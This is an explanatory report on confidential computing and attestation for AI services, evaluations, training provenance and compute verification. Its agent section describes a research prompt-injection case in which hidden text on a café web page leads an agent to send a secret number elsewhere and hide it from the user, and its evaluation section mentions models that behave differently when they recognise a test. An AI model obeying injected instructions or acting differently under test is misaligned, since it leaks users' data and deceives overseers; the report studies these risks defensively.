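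An attacker could also run an old version with a known flaw. WhatsApp originally allowed this because it accepted any image with a valid signature, however old. To prevent this, Meta made each proof expire after 90 days. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that web certificates commonly expire after about a week, so an attacker still has a long time to use a flawed version.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

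In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handled AI requests too demanding for a phone on servers with Apple's own chips. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices would send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Apple also promised to publish the software images of every production version and record them in an append-only log.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of NVIDIA GPUs in CC mode, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA specifies that the GPUs are Blackwells. This is probably the most prominent consumer use of NVIDIA's technology so far, and Apple offers more evidence than ordinary attestation does:

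- **Software.** Apple says it will publish all the binaries, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. For the host machine, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe open-source software that Google and Apple developed so that outsiders could inspect it.
- **Hardware.** Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine in the service, to make it harder to slip in a tampered one.
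- **Keys.** For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.
- **Research access.** Apple will provide research tools and let researchers use live servers in a research mode through its bug bounty programme.

With a second root of trust, Intel alone could not re-sign an altered CPU quote and have it accepted. Publishing the host software also helps, because many attacks on a confidential virtual machine start from the host. Apple includes the host in the trusted computing base instead of relying on the hardware to keep it out.

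For the original service, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers the source code of selected components. One of them filters the logs a server is allowed to send out, which could otherwise leak prompts. Outsiders cannot rebuild the whole system from source, so they still have to analyse many components as compiled programs.

NVIDIA claims that "no one, not even the system's builders, can look at their data". The hardware alone cannot guarantee this, because Apple writes the software that handles the readable prompt. The claim is true only if that software behaves as Apple describes.

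The Google Cloud version also launched without its full set of protections, which Apple said it would phase in during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the service was still in preview and that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year. A verifier should check which protections Apple has switched on before trusting the new service based on the original's reputation.

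### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta cannot normally read them. But a model needs the plain text to summarize them. Meta (2025) set three requirements for the service that produces these summaries. No other system may access the messages, any attempt to weaken that protection must stop the service or become publicly discoverable, and outside researchers must be able to check that the service meets the first two requirements.

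A request for a summary goes through these steps:

1. The app obtains an anonymous token from Meta. The token shows that the request comes from a real account without showing which one.
2. The app encrypts the messages for an attested machine and sends them through a relay that Fastly, a network company, operates. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but not the messages.
3. Meta's gateway receives the encrypted request from Fastly without the phone's address.
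4. An attested coordinating program passes the messages to a model that writes the summary. Another model checks that the summary meets Meta's standards. Both run in TEEs with NVIDIA GPUs.
5. The summary returns to the phone by the same route.

The relay matters because hardware attacks usually compromise one machine at a time. If Meta could recognise a particular user's request, it could send that request to a machine it had tampered with. This protection assumes that Fastly and Meta do not work together. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that Fastly's contract is with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the ultimate deterrent to collusion is the damage that discovery would do to Fastly's reputation.

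Hess and colleagues found 28 problems in 12 engineer-weeks, eight of them high-severity. By the end of their follow-up, Meta had fully resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the audit's table lists two of the high-severity problems as only partly resolved. NCC Group spent 115 person-days and found 21 problems, of which Meta fixed 16.

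The audits are persuasive evidence that the service did not store messages, because both firms published unflattering results even though Meta paid for the audits. They are weaker evidence about today's service, because both describe code that was still changing. At the time of the Trail of Bits review, the model servers did not yet verify the GPU's attestation, and Hess and colleagues recommended another review once that feature was complete.

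The auditors also describe Meta's log differently. Hess and colleagues call it a public append-only ledger. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no sign of the Merkle tree that this term implies, only a list of items that Cloudflare, another network company, signs and publishes. Their description is more specific and fits the Trail of Bits report's finding that the system relies on one honest central party. Unless Meta has changed this since, users must trust Cloudflare not to hide or remove entries.

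| | Apple on Google Cloud | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 |
| What outsiders can inspect | All binaries, as promised, and the host's source code | Virtual machine and container images, subject to terms |
| What stays private | Much of Apple's source code | Model weights and system prompts, except under a non-disclosure agreement |
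| Record of versions | Append-only log, promised in 2024 for the original service | Signed list at Cloudflare, at the time of the audit |
| Published outside audit | None cited in the companies' announcements | Two, both from 2025 |

Apple's approach is better for catching a silent update, because anyone can examine each new version. Meta's gives a regulator detailed findings it can use immediately, from people who read the private source code. A regulator should ask for both. NCC Group suggests that Meta deposit the private items with a third party, so that someone could establish exactly what the TEE had been running if a dispute arose.

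### The conflict with abuse monitoring

AI companies review some prompts to catch people who use their models for cyberattacks or other crimes, which they cannot do if they cannot see the prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic has since announced a way for eligible customers to keep the data on their own systems.

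A sealed service can still run automatic checks. For example, Meta's second model can reject a summary inside the TEE without showing it to anyone. Such checks work for a single harmful request, but an attacker can divide a plan into questions that each look innocent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across several requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the prompts and answers. The stored data stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls.

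Even a signal with only 16 possible values can carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about the prompt. Over 1,000 reviews, that could add up to 4,000 bits, enough for 500 characters of text if the program were written to leak it. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI's scheme limits each signal, but that the total over repeated reviews remains an open issue. A reviewer therefore has to examine how the program chooses its signals as well as how long they are.

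The law also limits what a provider can promise. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention, because the law requires it to report such material. A provider with such an exception cannot accurately say "We keep nothing" and should include the exception in the claim it asks others to verify.

Human review raises further problems. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on these systems, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. For example, if a sealed program wrongly suspends a customer, the staff who hear the appeal may not be able to see what the customer wrote.

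### Disclosure with a record the user can see

CORDE, a system that Shiina and colleagues presented in November 2026, is designed on the assumption that some data has to leave the TEE. Under its "confine or declare" rule, the program must keep everything derived from a user's prompt inside the TEE unless it first records what it will disclose, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read.

1. The program labels the user's data, and anything it computes from that data, with the user's identity.
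2. Before it discloses anything, it sends the exact content, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a separate TEE.
3. The ledger stores the record permanently, gives it the next number in that user's sequence and sends a confirmation.
4. Only then does the program release the data, and only to the recipient named in the record.
5. When the user asks for the log, the ledger signs the latest number, *n*, together with a fresh random number from the user. The user checks that records 1 to *n* are all present and correctly signed.

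If the provider deletes record 17, the user sees a gap. A provider could also try to write the records to one ledger and show the user another. To prevent this, before sending a prompt, the phone checks that the chat program is tied to a specific ledger key, and it later accepts only records signed with that key.

The researchers tested CORDE on an H100 with a 32-billion-parameter model. They ran 723 tasks from a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. They also observed the requests from outside the TEE, and all 13,402 matched a record exactly. When they deliberately made the ledger fail, the program did not send the data.

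The overhead was low partly because the agent worked slowly. The records added about 0.8 seconds to each task. If a faster model finished a task in 15 seconds, the same records would add about 5%, which is still acceptable. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without the log, so the test is weak evidence of how a capable agent would use its tools.

The main weakness is that somebody has to read the log. The agent made an average of 18.5 outside requests per task, so 20 tasks a day would produce about 370 records. In a demonstration, the stated reason for a harmful request was "execute the model-selected external tool", from which most users would learn nothing. People would need software to search the records.

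CORDE also assumes that the provider avoids conduct that would damage users' trust if discovered. This is reasonable for a company that depends on its customers, but not for one that a government has ordered to spy on them. A provider could record a message in a code that only it understands, and the user would not recognise the evidence in the log. If the ledger crashes badly enough, its records also become unreadable, and users cannot tell whether the crash was an accident or a cover-up.

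When the program monitors for abuse, a suspected attacker can also read the log and learn that the program has reported them and what it reported. A provider could delay showing the record, but users could not check for disclosures during the delay. The design works well as it is for diagnosing faults, where reports don't need to be hidden from the user.

### Tool calls by agents

An agent is a model that can use other services, such as search engines or calendars. Suppose the woman asks an agent what her haemoglobin level means, and it searches the web for that figure along with her age and symptoms. The search company now has those details. The attested program has behaved as designed, but attestation of the provider's machine can't show what the search company keeps.

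An outsider can also trick an agent into disclosing data. Shiina and colleagues gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to send the number to any outside service. They then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the number to another address without mentioning it to the user. The agent obeyed and answered with only the opening hours, but the log contained the request that included the number. A second agent inside the TEE read the saved conversation and reported the cause to the provider without revealing the number.

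The log exposed the leak but did not prevent it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed to stop such requests before they are sent. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine with an H100. A separate, more privileged program checks every tool call against a policy and records the decision in a tamper-evident log. The policy might allow the agent to search a medical database but not to send anything to an address it found on a web page.

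For medical or legal work, a provider should combine the two approaches and block all tools that the task does not need. A policy cannot block every revealing request, since some, such as a search for a rare disease, may also be useful. If the tool runs in a TEE, the agent can verify its attestation before sending data. Otherwise, the provider's claim should not cover data sent to the tool.

### Metadata, the app and other routes

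Encryption hides what a message contains but not when someone sent it or roughly how long it is. If a service answers some questions with "yes" or "no" and others with a page of text, an observer can learn something from the size of the answer. Both audits of Meta's service reported this leak. Bakos Lang and colleagues also describe how a malicious participant in a group chat might insert text that makes the model produce a summary of a recognisable length. Padding answers to a few standard sizes would reduce the leak but require sending more data. Meta accepted the remaining risk, which NCC Group rated as informational.

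The phone app can read the text before encryption and after decryption, so it can copy the text without involving the TEE. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp could write sensitive data from AI requests to logs on the phone. WhatsApp's source code is not public, and its users depend on Meta and the app stores to deliver a trustworthy version. A reviewer should therefore examine the app, including the links it displays, as well as the server software. NCC Group found that a malicious message could insert a link into the summary that would send the conversation to an attacker when the user tapped it. Meta has fixed this.

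Encryption also has to begin on the user's own device. If a clinic's chat page sends patients' questions to the clinic's web server, which forwards them to an attested model, the clinic can read everything in plain text on that server. The clinic could then store every conversation even if the model's provider truthfully claims to keep no copies.

The same model may be available both through an attested service and through an ordinary website or app that logs every prompt. Evidence about the attested service does not show how the website or app handles user data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's scheme is for eligible business and API customers, and that zero retention never applied to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. A provider should therefore limit its claim to prompts that arrive through a named, attested service.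 A regulator that wants to know how well the public is protected should also ask what share of all prompts goes through that service.

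## Verifying how a model was tested or trained

A hospital may know which model answers its patients and that nobody keeps their data, but it still relies on someone's test results to judge whether the model is safe to use. A developer can publish a score from a different model, or a score its model got after training on the test questions. A TEE can expose a swapped model, but dealing with training on the test questions also requires the auditor's help.

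### Turning a test score into evidence

A test has three inputs: the weights *W*, the questions *D* and the scoring code *S*. If all three enter a TEE, the attested program can hash them, run the test, and sign

hash(*W*) ‖ hash(*D*) ‖ hash(*S*) ‖ score ‖ nonce

Anyone can then check that this score came from exactly these inputs, without seeing any of them.

Without a TEE, either the auditor has to reveal its questions or the developer has to hand over its weights. The weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's readable weights just to keep a test secret. They also cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions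 in about half of 31 models.

Suppose an auditor has written 500 questions to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice about blood tests. The developer of the woman's chat model wants the result but won't release the weights, and the auditor won't release the questions. They could proceed as follows:

1. Both read the source code of the test program, rebuild it and note its hash.
2. A confidential virtual machine starts the program and creates a key pair. The developer and the auditor each send a nonce, check the CPU's and GPU's evidence for themselves, and confirm that the key belongs to the agreed program.
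3. The developer encrypts the weights for that key. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring code.
4. The program decrypts everything in protected memory, hashes it, puts the 500 questions to the model and scores the answers.
5. The program signs the result, sends it to both parties, deletes the inputs and shuts down.

The developer learns the score and the hash of the test. The auditor learns the score, the hash of the weights and possibly something about the model's design. Both can still cheat:

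| Cheat | Does the TEE prevent it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits a safer model than the one it sells | No, but the signed hash exposes it | Comparing the hash with the one in the service's signed answers |
| Developer trains on leaked questions | No | Writing new questions after the developer has committed to a hash |
| Developer trains the model to behave well when it recognises a test | No | Questions that resemble ordinary use |
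| Developer repeats the test and publishes the best score | No | A record of every run, including unfinished ones |
| Auditor writes scoring code that copies the weights into the result | Only if the program limits the output | The developer's review of the code |
| Auditor picks unfair or trivial questions | No | A regulator who reads the questions |

Limiting the output to a single score works well against theft of the model's weights. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can reveal at most log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits of information about the weights. If the program returned the model's full answers, a dishonest auditor could extract much more.

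Repeated testing is harder to spot. *Attestable Audits* reports that the same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on the same kind of multiple-choice test on three CPU set-ups, because the program picked words partly at random. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average. The worry is realistic, since Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading company tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and then published the best. The auditor can prevent unreported repeats by issuing one nonce per permitted run and asking for an explanation whenever a nonce produces no result.

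### From stand-in files to real secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a test of this kind in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the setup, a confidential container on Microsoft's cloud with an H100 and an AMD processor. OpenMined's PySyft software let each organisation inspect and approve the code before it ran. The old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set stood in for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a developer with a secret design would not accept.

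The design in *Attestable Audits* adds a public transparency log, where the TEE publishes each signed result. A TEE that later serves the model loads only weights whose hash appears in the log. The auditor shows its questions and code to a regulator, who can object to a bad test.

The prototype ran on CPUs only, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per parameter. The researchers sent it 500 prompts for each of three tests:

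| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in its introduction compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU. Most of the drop in scores comes from compressing the model, and little comes from the enclave itself. The high cost and lower scores should not discourage a regulator today, because both come from using hardware without a GPU.

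One of the paper's suggestions is to run the same test on two kinds of TEE. Governments that trust different chip makers can then each rely on the result from the TEE they trust. But this puts the weights and questions in both TEEs, so an attacker who breaks either one can steal them.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. The term "frontier-class" is generous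 for a small, inexpensive model from 2025, but the model's weights are a trade secret.

The developer and the auditor may also want to hide code from each other. Trask and colleagues let the developer hide parts of its program, and the auditor parts of its scoring code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. Both sides therefore have to trust the list and the software that enforces it, so that software is a good candidate for independent review.

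The main weakness of the August tests is that Google owned the model and also operated the machine it ran on. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break the secrecy, but here the cloud company had a motive to read the questions. An independent cloud would protect the questions better, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre. That may be a reasonable requirement for secret government tests.

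### PAL\*M's records of data, training and tests

A test score describes a finished model. Regulators also ask what went into it, and Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend signed records to the whole process:

| Stage | What the signed record states |
|---|---|
| Data | This processed data set came from that raw one, or this data set has these statistics |
| Training | This model came from that data, architecture, tokenizer and list of settings |
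| Later changes | This model is a fine-tuned or compressed version of that one |
| Testing | This model got this score on that test |
| Use | This answer, or this conversation, came from that model |

Each record contains hashes of the inputs and outputs. If the work used a GPU, the record also includes the GPU's attestation evidence. The CPU signs the whole record, so the developer can keep the data and weights private.

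**Large data sets.** A data set that fits in protected memory needs to be hashed only once, when the program loads it. Training sets are often too large for this, so the program fetches records from an ordinary disk as it needs them. The operator could swap a record after the program has hashed the file, as with a weights file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program uses it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

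PAL\*M's solution is a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

*M* = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

The records can be read in any order because multiplication gives the same result regardless of order. With a toy prime of 13 and records that hash to 5, 7 and 11, the product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13. If the operator replaces the second record with one that hashes to 9, the remainder becomes 1. The real prime is 2,048 bits long, so nobody can practically find a substitute that gives the same remainder. Each record's position is included in its hash, so the operator also cannot supply record 9 when the program requests record 2. The method assumes that the program reads every record exactly once. For work on part of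 a data set, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree instead.

**Set-up and cost.** The prototype ran on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and one H100 with 94 GB of memory. The confidential virtual machine used TDX and had 128 GB. The researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch and used three newer models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for the other tasks. These are the increases in running time for the first model and for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same confidential machine without PAL\*M:

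| Task | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Preparing the data | 0.4% | 60% |
| Computing statistics of the data | 0.02% | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the new total. In their abstract, they claim less than 11% for common operations, but by the same method the overhead is 11.2% for the MMLU test and 11.4% for a 50-question chat. The large figures for data on disk matter less than they seem to, because a developer prepares a data set once and can reuse the record. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds for any task, so the percentage overhead is high for a quick task such as counting words and very low for training.

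The method should also scale to the largest data sets. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens in records of 1,024 tokens, hashing all the records would take one processor core about 410 days, or a thousand cores about ten hours.

**Excluded attacks.** PAL\*M assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as designed. It excludes denial of service, physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU, and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or power use. The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, but their analysis treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit and so doesn't test whether the link between them is secure. These exclusions are probably acceptable to a regulator who suspects a company's managers of lying about their data, but not to a treaty inspector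 facing a state that owns the building and has physical access to the hardware.

### What changes with a long training run

Training a large model takes weeks or months, whereas a test can take minutes. Machines fail during that time, and the developer resumes training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Each restart creates a new virtual machine with new keys, and it loads a checkpoint that has been stored on a disk the operator controls.

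A training record therefore has to cover one segment at a time. It should contain the data used and the hashes of the checkpoints at the start and end. PAL\*M assumes that the training program creates the starting weights, so its training record has no entry for them. Its fine-tuning record does have one, and a restarted run could use the same form. The checkpoint would also have to include the partial product of the multiset hash. Otherwise, after a crash halfway through the data, the new machine would have no proof of which data records the old one had read.

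Developers also return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes badly. This is legitimate, but it means the signed records can branch. A verifier can trace where the final weights came from by following one branch, but needs all of them to work out how much computing the developer used, and can't tell from the final branch whether others exist.

The data is the weakest part of the record. A hash proves that the program used a particular file, but not that the file was obtained lawfully. The researchers' record can prove that they trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, but not that the novelists agreed. An attested program can check narrower claims, for example by searching the data for titles on a publisher's list and signing the number of matches. Consent and lawfulness depend on facts outside the file, so a regulator still needs contracts and witnesses.

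### Chaining the steps, and where the chain breaks

Signed records form a chain if the output hash of each step is an input hash of the next. For the woman's chat model, it might look like this:

1. Raw text *A* became training data *B*.
2. Training on *B* produced model *C*.
3. Fine-tuning *C* on medical conversations *D* produced model *E*.
4. Compressing *E* to four bits produced model *F*.
5. Model *F* gave dangerous advice on 6 of the auditor's 500 questions.

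The verifier checks every signature, looks up every program's hash and confirms that the letters match. If the developer secretly added a round of training between steps 3 and 4, the model entering step 4 would not be *E*, and the chain would fail verification.

A complete chain can still be misleading. Ansari lists distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, as one way to get around a rule based on training compute. If text *A* came from a huge unreported model, every later link would still be genuine. The chain also provides no information about training runs outside it.

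For the largest models, the chain fails at step 2 because today's attestation covers only one virtual machine with at most eight GPUs. The EU's extra duties begin at 10^25 training operations. If each GPU sustains 10^15 operations per second, a reasonable round figure for a B200, eight of them would need about 40 years to reach that threshold. Reaching it in 100 days would take almost 1,200 GPUs, or about 145 servers. Training also commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so eight B200s have enough memory to train a model of roughly 90 billion parameters.

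When many servers train one model, each computes corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the servers then average these corrections over a network. A server's record can prove which data that server read, but not that the corrections it received from the others came from declared data on attested machines. A single unattested server could therefore influence the whole model, even if every other server signed a truthful record of what it received.

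Closing this gap would require every server to attest to the others before exchanging anything, protect the traffic between them, and contribute to a joint record of all participants. No physical law or chip limitation prevents this. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could prove its own share and a verifier could combine the hashes, but they leave this and the problem of corrupted machines for future work. Rubin's 72-GPU boundary would leave fewer gaps to close. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms that treaties need most, which still seems right for frontier models.

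A developer can start the chain at *C* without waiting for all of this, and attest only the fine-tuning, compression and testing, which often fit on eight GPUs. The regulator would have to take the developer's word for the origin of *C* but would know exactly what happened to it afterwards, which covers much of what can go wrong between a safety test and a release.

### What a true score is worth

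One argument for attested testing is its low cost. PAL\*M ran all of MMLU on an 8-billion-parameter model in under nine minutes, which costs less than a dollar at $4 per GPU-hour. A regulator gets a score that it can tie to the model on sale, and auditors can reuse good questions instead of having to discard them after testing one developer. TEEs also allow some tests that would otherwise not happen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, whose questions may be too sensitive to send to any company. Trask and colleagues note that some important tests examine a model's internal activity, which an ordinary API does not expose. In a TEE, the auditor's code can examine that activity without giving the auditor the weights.

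Google is promoting its own cloud here, and Isaac and colleagues concede that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential. A TEE mainly protects against accidents when the auditor already trusts the developer, and is much more useful when the auditor doesn't.

Even a verified score proves little if the test was badly chosen. A chat model could avoid toxic language in 97.6% of cases and still tell a user to ignore a dangerously low haemoglobin level. A model might also recognise the test and behave differently, or the developer might run ten attested tests and advertise only the three that the model passed. A signature could even make matters worse if the public takes "cryptographically verified" to mean "safe".

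I think the sceptic is right about what a signature proves, but wrong to conclude that it doesn't help with bad tests.

The auditor's published hash commits it to a fixed set of questions. Once the auditor retires the test, it can release the questions, and anyone can confirm that they were the ones used to produce the score and judge whether they were good. With an ordinary secret test, critics have to trust the auditor's account of what it asked. A regulator can also require developers to name their tests in advance and log every result, so they can't advertise only the tests they passed.

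None of this helps against a model that can tell when it is being tested, and it doesn't replace experts who can identify dangerous medical advice. A regulator with a small budget should pay for better test questions before paying for attestation. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations intended to be secure and scientifically rigorous, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Those standards would be more useful if they covered how auditors choose their questions in addition to attestation.

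## Verifying what a provider is not doing on its other chips

A regulator may have a reliable test score for a deployed model and still worry that its developer is training a more dangerous one in another building. Attestation shows that a particular machine started particular software, but not that every other machine was idle. A GPU with CC mode off produces no evidence about its work, and neither does a GPU that the provider never declared, so the regulator cannot use attestation to detect either one.

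A provider's promise to keep no copies of user data is easier to check than a claim about what its other chips are not doing, because encryption can ensure that only attested code reads the data. No similar mechanism reveals the provider's other computing. The provider can supply the chips, electricity and text for a secret training run without needing a key from anyone else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. One signed report can establish that something happened, but proving that something did not happen requires a report from every chip and a reason to believe that the list of chips is complete.

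### What 2% of the chips can do

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and reports 98,000 of them, all of which pass attestation. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. In 90 days, the 2,000 unreported chips could perform

2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so the hidden chips could train a 70-billion-parameter model on almost 15 trillion tokens.

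In 90 days, the hidden chips reach 62% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Share of chips unreported | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 579 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 145 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 58 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29 |

The chips hidden in the 2% gap therefore could not complete a training run above the EU's threshold within three months, but they could complete most of one. If the company then finished the training on declared chips, its records would show only the last 4 × 10^24 operations. Some researchers want the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations, which the hidden chips would need four years to reach. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is fifty times the capacity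 of the hidden chips.

Smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning, would fit easily on the 2,000 chips. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the chips could do 1% of that in a day and a half, which is long enough to remove the safety training from a model that had passed every test.

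The company could also report every chip but hide some of the hours they run. All 100,000 chips need only 43 hours to perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations. The company could switch off CC mode, describe the two-day gap as maintenance, and return to service with every chip passing attestation. A regulator therefore has to account for how every chip spends its time, as well as confirm that the chip exists.

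### What a claim of absence needs

Attestation becomes more useful once the regulator knows which reports to expect. If it has a list of 100,000 chips and receives 98,000 reports, it can ask about the other 2,000. This takes several additions:

| Addition | What it contributes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The number of chips that the provider has to account for | Chips bought through intermediaries, or from another maker |
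| Serial numbers tied to attestation keys | Proof that the chip answering is the one on the list | Chips that never answer |
| Location checks | The approximate place where each chip runs | A move within the margin of error |
| Inspection | Sight of the silent, broken or stored chips | Buildings that nobody knows about |
| Power or network monitoring | Signs that chips are doing more than the provider declared | Work small enough to hide in the measurement error |
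| A rule that chips run only attested work | A reason to treat missing evidence as a violation | Hidden chips, unless the hardware enforces the rule |

Serial numbers need to be backed by cryptographic keys because anyone can copy a label. Brazilian magazine Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case that American prosecutors brought in March. They allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that some $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims. A replica with a copied serial number could not sign a fresh challenge with the key that NVIDIA had burned into the missing GPU.

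Inspection works well for chips in known buildings. The example company has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and 250 of the servers are unreported. If all 12,500 are in halls that the inspector can enter, checking 149 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one unreported server. But even checking every server in those halls will not find the 250 if they are in an undeclared warehouse.

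Power monitoring has a similar problem of scale. An H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the hidden servers would draw up to about 2.5 megawatts out of a total of about 125. A meter for the whole site could miss a difference that small. Ansari also found no published study of how often power measurements wrongly suggest a training run. Baker and colleagues propose putting sensors on individual chips or racks and comparing the readings with the work the provider declared. Suspicious signs would include jobs that run unnecessarily slowly and chips that draw more power than their declared jobs need. Sensors on every chip would give the smallest errors, but this would require making and installing millions of them.

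Network monitoring conflicts with confidential computing. A tap between the chips can reveal undeclared work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key. Blackwell's encrypted links protect a model from the operator, but they also prevent a verifier without the key from reading the traffic. Hopper's links are unencrypted, so a tap can read what passes over them.

### How ready the tools are

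In April 2026, several months before his taxonomy for inference, Ansari published a taxonomy of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI. It groups them into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that require R&D have no working prototype, and speculative ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms appear at two levels because a simple version is easier to build than a robust one.

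| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification for cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusal of cloud access; export controls; reporting above a compute threshold; controls on chip-making equipment |
| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion; power monitoring specific to AI; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries | Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Limits on cluster size; full controls on chip production |
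| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; tamper-resistant location hardware | TEE attestation of workloads; proof of training; sealed monitoring processors; attestation that withstands a state | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Limits on links built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

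Inspection, coarse power monitoring, registries and software location checks are the additions closest to use, and a regulator could use them to find a large gap. The mechanisms that would show what every chip had computed are mostly in the third row. One of these is the sealed monitoring processor, which would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and record the instructions and data passing in and out. Its designers say it could support negative claims by accounting for all the chip's computation, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

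Ansari's reason for placing TEE attestation of workloads in the third row is partly out of date. He cites an earlier paper for the claim that confidential computing does not support multiple GPUs, but it now supports eight. His rating still seems right for frontier training, but too cautious for a test or chat service that fits on one server.

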